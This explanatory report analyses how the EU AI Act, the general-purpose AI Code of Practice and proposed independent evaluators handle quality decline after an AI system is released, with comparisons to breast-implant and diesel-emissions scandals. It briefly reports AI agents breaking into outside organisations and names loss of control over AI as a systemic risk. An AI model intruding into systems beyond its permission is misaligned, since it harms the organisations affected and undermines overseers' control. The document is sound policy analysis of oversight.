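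Each provider must write a monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to set a template and a list of required elements in a binding act by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. When it proposed the amendment, which the European Parliament and Council later adopted with changes, the Commission said that dropping the prescribed plan would give providers more flexibility. A binding list could have required every provider to state how often it retests and how large a fall in accuracy would lead it to act. Guidance can recommend this, but providers don't have to follow the recommendation.

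If correcting a non-conforming system is not enough, Article 20 requires the provider to withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The authorities hear of the problem only if the system presents a risk or has caused a serious incident. Article 73 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of one:

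| Serious incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Retraining the system to fix the fault could also destroy evidence of what caused it.

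### When the monitoring duty begins

It is unclear when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. Under Article 113, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III are postponed. Those sections contain the high-risk classification, the technical requirements, and the duties in Articles 12, 19, 20 and 26. Article 113 does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in products under Section A of Annex I. The amendment gives this reading some support. The old Article 113 delayed the classification rule for these products "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, and the new version drops those words.

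The rest of the Act points to a later start. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply yet. The monitoring is supposed to show continuous compliance with requirements that do not apply yet either. Above all, Article 111(2) exempts older systems from the whole Act, including Article 72, and every system on sale in December 2026 counts as older.

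The better reading is therefore that the monitoring duty begins in practice with the high-risk requirements, in December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Commission could remove the remaining doubt in its guidance on monitoring plans.

### How a slow decline goes unreported

Suppose the hiring tool ranks 8 in every 100 suitable applicants too low at release, and 20 in every 100 two years later. A large employer with 1,000 suitable applicants a year would then overlook 120 more of them a year than at release. This is a serious loss of quality, but a missed interview is not on the list of serious incidents, and no single day stands out as the one when the tool got worse.

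The errors could still qualify as a serious incident on one ground on the list. If they fall mainly on older applicants, they may breach EU equality law. Somebody would first have to compare results by age across many applications. An employer with thirty applicants over 55 would probably put the pattern down to chance. The provider has more data but may not know the applicants' ages.

Gradual decline can also contribute to a death without anyone noticing the connection. A tool that sorts emergency patients might send slightly more of the seriously ill to the low-priority queue each month. The definition of a serious incident includes a "malfunctioning" that indirectly leads to harm, so such a death would count. But patients die in emergency departments every week, and the staff may have no reason to suspect the tool.

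Medical-device law deals with this through trend reporting. Under Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. The lawyers Abbady and van den Bosch, in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, describe the AI Act as heavily inspired by product safety laws such as this one, but its Articles 72 and 73 contain no equivalent. AI in medical devices is still subject to the device rule, but no similar rule covers AI used in hiring, credit or education.

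For these systems, much depends on the level at which the provider sets its monitoring alarm. A provider can choose that level badly without meaning to hide a problem. Suppose 50 employers use the hiring tool equally often and the provider tracks average accuracy across all of them. If accuracy at one employer falls from 90% to 60%, the average falls by only 0.6 points, which looks like noise. Declaring a cautious accuracy figure can have a similar effect. If a tool scored 92% in tests but the provider declared "at least 85%" in the instructions and set its alarm there, accuracy could fall seven points before anyone had to investigate.

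An authority would have to see the plan and the figures before it could object that such a plan is too weak for Article 72, or that the provider already had reason to think the system no longer conformed. Under internal control, no notified body reads the plan, and Article 72 does not require the provider to send its monitoring results to anyone.

### What national authorities can demand

According to the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, a provider must give market surveillance authorities the documents that demonstrate conformity and the logs it controls if they make a reasoned request. Under Article 74, authorities also get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if checks based on the data and documents have proved insufficient.

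The EU's general regulation on market surveillance adds powers that are more useful for checking quality over time. Authorities can inspect premises unannounced and obtain samples of a product under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them use these powers remotely. An authority could subscribe to the hiring tool as an ordinary employer and, every six months, submit a new set of applications that experts had already judged. The provider would not know which customer was the inspector. This would test the product as customers receive it, and Annex VII leaves such testing optional even for notified bodies.

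Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of an Annex III system if the documents don't show whether the system has broken the rules. If the missing information concerns a general-purpose model inside the system, the authority can ask the AI Office for it, and the Office has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

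When an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. Article 82 also covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Even if courts decide that Article 15 only governs how a provider designs its system, an authority could therefore still act against a well-designed system that had become dangerous through drift.

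The weak point is how the authority comes to suspect a problem. It can start investigations on its own initiative, and under Article 85 anyone may complain to it. But rejected applicants seldom know how the tool ranked them, and a slow decline produces few incident reports. An authority would have to run its own tests to find such a decline, and that takes staff. Member states have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The deadline was August 2025.

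### The powers of the AI Office

The AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. Under Article 75a, the Office can inspect premises and order a company to provide access to its system and explain it. It can also order the company to retain data, which would stop the company from deleting logs after six months. A company that resists may face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

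Article 75a also allows the AI Office to appoint independent external experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance. Systems that never needed a notified body could then receive a third-party audit from an auditor the provider did not choose. Such an auditor could retest a developer's hiring tool on recent applications a year after release. However, the article sets no schedule for such audits and does not require the Office to order any.

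The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand a provider's documentation and further information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model or its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask for corrective measures, restrict the model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

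These evaluations cover legal compliance and large-scale risks. A decline in a model's ability to summarise contracts would be unlikely to prompt one, even though it would directly affect any high-risk system built on the model.

### Use of the powers since August 2026

The best-documented use of these powers so far is the request for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Dozens of companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the subjects included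 cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The requests came after AI agents had broken into outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic both received questions about such incidents, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The requests also covered external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. This supports public supervision, since a provider's own account of its monitoring was not enough and an authority could demand more.

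In September the Commission's spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were less sure how far the Commission's powers extend. One reason for doubt is that the Act does not cover testing before a model reaches the market, and some of the incidents happened during tests.

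Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In its proposal for the amendment, the Commission estimated that the AI Office's new tasks, including supervising systems built on a company's own model, would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could transfer from other work.

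By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups pointed out that the most demanding duties for general-purpose models rely on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including the results of the providers' own evaluations.

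## The case for independent evaluators who continue after release

A notified body is independent of the provider but does most of its work before the system is sold. The provider can watch its own system every day but has reasons to overlook its faults. Some researchers therefore want an outside evaluator to keep checking a system for as long as it is in use.

For the hiring tool, the evaluator might take 500 recent applications every quarter, have experts judge them, and compare the tool's error rate with the previous quarter's. If the rate rose, the evaluator could ask for the logs and a list of recent updates.

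When the Act was still a Commission proposal, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) argued in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* that conformity assessment and post-market monitoring are both audits, although the proposal seldom used the word. Their argument provided some of the basis for the view that independent evaluators should continue their work after release.

If monitoring after release is an audit, then under internal control the provider of a hiring tool audits itself for as long as the tool is in use. Mökander and colleagues mainly recommended translating vague concepts into verifiable criteria and strengthening the safeguards around internal checks. Neither recommendation strictly requires a permanent outside evaluator, but one would be an obvious safeguard. Verifiable criteria matter just as much to the case for independent evaluators, because Article 15 still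 doesn't say how large a fall in accuracy is too large. An evaluator who reports every quarter could therefore have the same dispute with the provider each time.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much more detailed plan. It covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security and judge their practices against standards, using information the public can't see. When the researchers surveyed the field in December 2025, they found that outside assessments were one-off. Most evaluators had only black-box access, so they could send inputs and read outputs but not look inside the system. Companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders test them again.

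The plan has four levels, and at each higher level the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The costs are the researchers' own rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor may still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, the model's written reasoning, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
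| 2 (moderate) | Months at least | Partial access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, incident records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
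| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits, several separate audit teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor runs its own tests but largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether the company ran them as described, and asks staff how they make release decisions in practice. It also checks that the audited model is the one the company has deployed.

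A level 3 auditor reviews training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. A level 4 auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare level 4 audits to the verification of arms control treaties, and suggest they might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027 if investment began soon. This timetable makes the plan less useful against degradation, because extensive monitoring over several years begins only at level 3. A company that followed all the current recommendations would get a thorough assessment at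 one point in time and a little monitoring.

### Continuous assurance

Under the continuous assurance plan from Brundage and colleagues, the frequency of each check depends on how fast its subject changes. An auditor would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, a large training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as a system's settings and how people use it, and alert the auditor when the system departed from what the audit had covered.

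The automated tests are meant to catch configuration drift, in which a developer leaves the model untouched but changes how the product behaves by rewriting its standing instructions, loosening a filter or sending some requests to a different model. If a developer starts sending evening requests to a smaller model to save money, an auditor who tests only on weekday mornings will miss the change, but an automated test that runs every hour should detect it on the first evening.

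An alert only shows that something has changed, and somebody still has to decide whether the change matters. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. They add that AI systems may change far more often than other regulated products, and that the changes may be subtle or gradual. They propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. This works well for a new model version but less well for a decline of a tenth of a percentage point each week, since no single week breaks an assumption.

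The researchers also acknowledge that even at level 4, audits can't provide absolute guarantees. They warn of what they call an abstraction error, in which an audit is right about the system it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, an auditor might show that a developer's main chatbot is well controlled but miss a riskier version that the developer built for one customer.

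The plan mostly leaves out everyday accuracy. Its four risk categories are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Unintended behaviour can include unreliable performance, but only where it could plausibly cause large-scale harm. Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with 300 recent entries in a database of AI incidents. They excluded a case of made-up citations in a book on machine learning because it did no very significant harm. A chatbot that slowly gets worse at summarising contracts would probably be excluded for the same reason.

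The plan also excludes companies that only build products on other developers' models, such as the provider of the hiring tool. The researchers point out that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

### What the EU asks of the most capable models

The EU already has a milder version of this arrangement for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter that providers of these models can sign to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The chapter does not apply to high-risk systems. Its lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety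 & Security Chapter*.

A company that signs must have independent external evaluators test its model for systemic risks, with two exemptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the company does not need evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one already proven safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The company must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning, and versions with the fewest safety restrictions.

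A company that uses an exemption has to justify it in its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. If it hired an evaluator, it has to explain why it chose that one.

These formal evaluations are part of a full risk assessment, which the company carries out before release and repeats when certain conditions arise. The company does not have to repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a later assessment may involve less outside testing than the first.

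To support monitoring after release, Measure 3.5 of the Code requires the company to give "an adequate number" of external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, that version's written reasoning, and the matching version with the fewest safety restrictions. Models that count as similarly safe are exempt here too. The company must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants, and it needs the evaluators' permission to train its models on their tests.

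The company also may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test and publish responsibly. Evaluators must not, for example, deliberately disrupt the service or use their findings as a threat. The company can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings.

Of all the EU's AI rules, this measure comes closest to providing for independent evaluation that continues after release. But it gives evaluators access without requiring anyone to use it. A company could publish its criteria, give three university groups access and comply even if none of them tested the model again after the first month. The Code does not set a number of evaluators or a testing schedule, and it does not require the company to pay for their work.

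The rules on updating the Model Report are firmer. Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been seriously undermined. Further training, new tools, new uses or a serious incident can all give it such grounds. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. The AI Office then gets the updated report within five business days.

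For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe. The company is the first to judge whether the model has changed. If it is wrong, an outside evaluator with continuing access might notice, and so might the AI Office, which has its own powers to evaluate models.

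### Who may act as an evaluator

None of this works if a company can hire a friendly or incompetent evaluator. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that the EU was the only jurisdiction to require evaluations of general-purpose models, yet it had no standards for the quality of those evaluations. They proposed, among other things, that evaluations be reproducible and that their results hold outside the test setting.

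The AI Office has since begun work on standards for evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to discuss the qualifications and independence of evaluators that companies engage under the Code. It did not cover the experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations, so separate requirements could apply to them.

At the workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, the aim is to develop a system that scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should understand the relevant risk, such as biological risk, and know how to test models for it. They should also be free from the provider's managerial,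 financial or operational influence.

Participants responded positively overall but raised some concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office responded at the meeting and in a written report. It describes the positions in the report as its current views, which may change as the field develops.

Financial independence would need clarifying. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client who pays 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees as a threat to the auditor's independence. An evaluator of frontier models would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%. If the market has only 5 to 15 companies, few evaluators could manage that without other work, and the researchers suggest the limit may have to be higher.

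A score for qualifications and independence also doesn't measure how long an evaluator stays. The AI Office has started to look at that separately. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access for an extended period. The workshop's questions include whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term, on what grounds a company may delay or black out findings, and who should grade the evaluators.

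The call cites the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. Its more than 100 signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter followed public calls for embedded evaluators by the heads of several AI companies. The signatories want these evaluators to have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, a direct line to the company's board, and funding that continues even if their findings are unflattering. They say embedded evaluation complements other kinds of oversight.

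### Ordinary loss of quality

The Code covers systemic risk, and most loss of quality isn't a systemic risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the four risks that every signatory must manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Monitoring under Measure 3.5 is meant to determine whether such risks have become unacceptable.

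Suppose an update makes a general-purpose model worse at reading CVs. The provider's case for the model's safety is unaffected, so the decline gives it no reason to revise the Model Report early. Read literally, the Code would still require the six-monthly report, because a capability has changed. But that report covers systemic risks and could satisfy the Code without mentioning CVs. A company that had built a hiring tool on the model would not learn about the decline from the report, which in any case goes to the AI Office.

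The Code does cover one kind of degradation, a decline in safeguards. If a filter at release blocks 99% of requests for help making a pathogen, and a year later blocks 90%, the drop in quality also raises systemic risk. A large drop in the effectiveness of safeguards is one of the Code's grounds for reviewing the company's whole safety framework before the yearly review is due.

Some monitoring methods the Code suggests, such as collecting user feedback and supporting public leaderboards, could also reveal ordinary decline. But the Code would not require a company that noticed it this way to tell anyone.

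High-risk systems have no equivalent of Measure 3.5. A university group that wanted to retest the hiring tool every quarter would need the provider's consent, or would have to buy the tool like any other customer.

### Cost and confidentiality

Companies' first objection is usually cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, supports third-party assessments in appropriate contexts, which falls well short of supporting a permanent auditor. AI Office officials and independent experts also wrote in the journal *Science* that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without excessive burdens, according to MLex's *AI evaluations should avoid excessive burdens, EU officials say in joint article* (2026).

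Several million dollars a year is a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing. For the provider of a hiring tool with 50 customers, even the cheapest level in the plan, at $300,000, would add $6,000 to each customer's bill. But most of that money pays for specialists who look for dangerous capabilities, which isn't necessary for a hiring tool. If two experts each spend ten minutes on each of 500 applications, each quarterly retest takes about 170 hours of their time, and a year of retests takes less than half of one full-time job. Checking ordinary quality continuously may therefore be much cheaper than auditing a frontier developer, at least where experts can judge a case quickly.

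Confidentiality is a harder problem, because an evaluator with deep access could leak a model's parameters, which are worth a great deal to competitors and criminals, and each further month of access adds to the risk. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), however, argues that outside assessments are indispensable because they identify a broader range of risks and maintain public confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, as buyers' advisers do before a merger. Software can also let an evaluator run tests hosted by the company while hiding the model from the evaluator and the tests from the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such tool, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

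These measures protect the company's secrets, but checking everyday quality also requires real cases, which belong to customers and the public. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for very broad access, except to customers' sensitive data. That exception is reasonable when the evaluator is looking for dangerous capabilities, since it can write its own test questions. But an evaluator of the hiring tool who never saw a current CV could easily miss a change in how applicants write them. The evaluator would need applicants' consent, anonymised samples, or some other lawful route to recent data.

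### Too few evaluators, too close to the companies

Few people can evaluate the most capable models, and a team that spends two years inside one developer can't test another's models in that time. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter also expected demand for evaluators to grow. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better criterion. Under the Code, a shortage of evaluators can also excuse a company from external evaluation entirely.

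Brundage and colleagues would ease the shortage by letting a lead auditor bring in specialists from several organisations. They would also let people who recently worked for a developer, or who own shares in it, do narrow technical tasks if someone else leads the audit and the conflicts of interest are made public. This is probably unavoidable for now, though it makes independence harder to defend.

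In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) thinks that existing safeguards are far too weak and criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and can't stop an evaluator from worrying about access to the next model. In one invented example, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times the salary during the evaluation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

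Evaluators who continue after release have especially strong reason to worry about future access, because their work depends on keeping it. The Code's ban on retaliation would arguably stop a company from cutting off an evaluator in the middle of a test, but retaliation would be much harder to prove if the company chose a different applicant the following year.

A permanent evaluator can also gradually start giving advice. If it tells a developer that the company's monitoring misses certain failures and then helps design a replacement, it will be judging its own work when it later reports on whether the new monitoring works. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting, but they also expect auditors to work closely with companies and to let the companies fix problems before the results come out. They point to security testing, where outside testers attack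 a company's systems and then help improve them.

Fixing a fault before publication is good for users, but it can leave the fault out of the record of quality over time. If an evaluator finds in March that accuracy has fallen from 92% to 85%, and publishes only after the provider has restored it, the earlier and later reports both show 92% and customers never learn about the drop. The evaluator should publish the original result with its date, along with the correction.

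The AI Office has put cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators on the agenda for January. A cooling-off period would delay staff moves between an evaluator and a company it has judged, which would make job offers less tempting but shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Rotation can make degradation harder to measure, because a new evaluator with new test cases and a stricter marking scheme may report a fall in accuracy that never happened. Successors should therefore score some of the old cases again to distinguish a change in the system from a change in the marking.

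## The case against relying on paid audits, and the record in other fields

Most plans for outside audits of AI let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. Sceptics think this can make an audit worse than no audit. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to keep the work narrow, and a narrow audit still produces a certificate. If the auditor of the hiring tool confirms only that a retesting policy exists, employers who see the certificate may stop checking the rankings themselves.

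Critics, including Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, call this audit-washing. According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices*, Goodman and Tréhu think a poor audit is meaningless at best, and at worst distracts from or even excuses the harm it should have exposed. They propose common standards for audits rather than fewer audits. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) also favors external audits over internal ones, but argues that standards written by the industry lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

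In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power observed that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. The same objection applies to the quality management system that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected instead that the 2021 draft of the Act hardly used outside auditors. It let most providers assess themselves against standards from private bodies, and it gave the people affected no right to complain. The final Act added the right to complain but left most of the self-assessment in place.

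### Why a provider might stop at the minimum

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model the sceptics' suspicion mathematically, with a provider, a deployer, and a regulator that can punish only what it has evidence of. The provider decides how open its system is to inspection and how much effort to put into reducing harm. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system.

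In the model, buyers demand a minimum of openness, such as certain documents or a certificate. Going beyond it costs money, wins no extra customers and makes it easier to find evidence against the provider, so the provider stops there. Its effort to reduce harm, e, depends on how exposed it is to penalties:

e = (λF / k) × (H + Δ)

Here λF is the expected penalty, k is the cost of reducing harm, H is the exposure from the provider's own openness and the deployer's monitoring, and Δ is the exposure from independent audits outside the provider's control. (The formula applies until e is large enough to eliminate the harm.) A deployer that can't easily switch products has little use for evidence of a fault, so it monitors less, H falls, and the provider makes less effort. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the provider meets every visible requirement but does less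 about harm than would be best for society.

In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the provider does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, it is 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. By the paper's formula, less than half that audit strength would have been enough to bring it to zero, however hard it was to switch.

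Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration, so they don't predict how well real audits work. The model is also static, so nothing in it degrades. Within the model, though, independent audit rights are the strongest single remedy, while an audit that the provider controls adds almost nothing to Δ. The dispute is therefore about which real audits qualify as independent.

Sceptics favour liability as one alternative. If a provider has to pay whenever its system causes harm, it has a reason to prevent the harm even if nobody can inspect the system. EU law offers only part of this. The Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability directive in October 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. An applicant whom the hiring tool ranked too low would struggle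 to prove the defect, and the directive doesn't cover a missed interview as damage.

### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants around the world. Around 2000, its managers began filling some of them with industrial silicone instead of medical gel to save money. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that PIP kept its purchases of industrial silicone out of its books and falsified invoices to make it seem that it had bought enough medical gel. The industrial silicone went into implants at random.

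The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that PIP had chosen. It had to audit the quality system, examine the design file, and check periodically that PIP followed the approved system. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

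French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after receiving information about possible problems in 2009. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. Many couldn't find out whether theirs came from PIP, and even those who knew could learn what was inside only by having them removed.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed in 2012 and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed PIP, which is doubtful because the invoices were falsified. Testing implants would have been a better check. If half of PIP's implants had contained industrial silicone, an inspector who tested five at random would have missed it only about 3% of the time.

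The German courts referred the case to the EU Court, which ruled in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies do their work to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients can claim damages from them.

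This rule is weak because a notified body that makes only announced visits is unlikely to come across such evidence. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen ask how TÜV Rheinland could have learned of the fraud except from public sources. In their view, certification isn't meant to detect fraud and depends largely on companies' willingness to follow the rules.

Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. French courts disagreed with one another. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 and awarded some 1,600 women interim payments of about €3,000 each, but an appeal court reversed this in 2015. The Toulon judges thought that American regulators' findings in 2000 about PIP should have prompted TÜV Rheinland to act, while the appeal judges considered those findings irrelevant. In 2021, the Paris court of appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

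The EU changed the rules for notified bodies before most of these cases were over. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, these bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. They must also check that the amount of raw material the manufacturer bought matches the number of devices it made, a requirement aimed at PIP's method.

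The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would relax some of these rules by limiting unannounced audits to cases with a specific cause for concern and allowing two years between routine audits where there are no safety issues. The Commission's evaluation had found that the stricter rules were making devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' association, describes the proposal as a way to focus scrutiny where risks are greatest. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal was still under debate in September 2026. It would save money on auditing careful manufacturers, but a company like PIP, whose paperwork looked fine for years, might again never receive a surprise visit.

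The AI Act is closer to the old medical device rules than to the new ones. The 1993 directive mentioned unannounced visits as an option, whereas Annex VII of the Act provides for periodic audits without saying whether they may be unannounced. Notified bodies' duty to act on evidence probably carries over, because the EU Court based it partly on the rule that they must suspend or withdraw a certificate when a product no longer complies, and Article 44 of the AI Act contains much the same rule.

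### Diesel cars

Before September 2017, a new car model in the EU had to pass an emissions test on rollers in a laboratory. The test lasted about 20 minutes and followed a sequence of speeds that every carmaker knew in advance. The carmaker chose and paid the organisation that carried out the test.

Researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation rather than a carmaker, commissioned the work. The results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised laboratory tests and fully switched on the emission controls only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide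 had the software.

Many European diesels from other manufacturers also exceeded the emissions limit several times over on the road. Engineers who know the test will design the car to do well on it, which explains some of the gap between laboratory and road results without cheating like Volkswagen's. An auditor repeating the laboratory test would have got a good result every year.

In September 2017, the EU replaced the laboratory test for new car models with one that lasts about 30 minutes. It also required new models to pass a road test, where they were at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Authorities and accredited independent laboratories now test cars that customers have already driven, up to an age of five years or 100,000 kilometres. Since September 2020, each member state has had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. The Commission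 can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

Diesels approved under the newer rules emit far less nitrogen oxide on the road than earlier ones. Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that better checks can improve the product and not just the paperwork. The checks on used cars are also the closest parallel to testing an AI system after release, because they test the product customers are using.

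### Large online platforms

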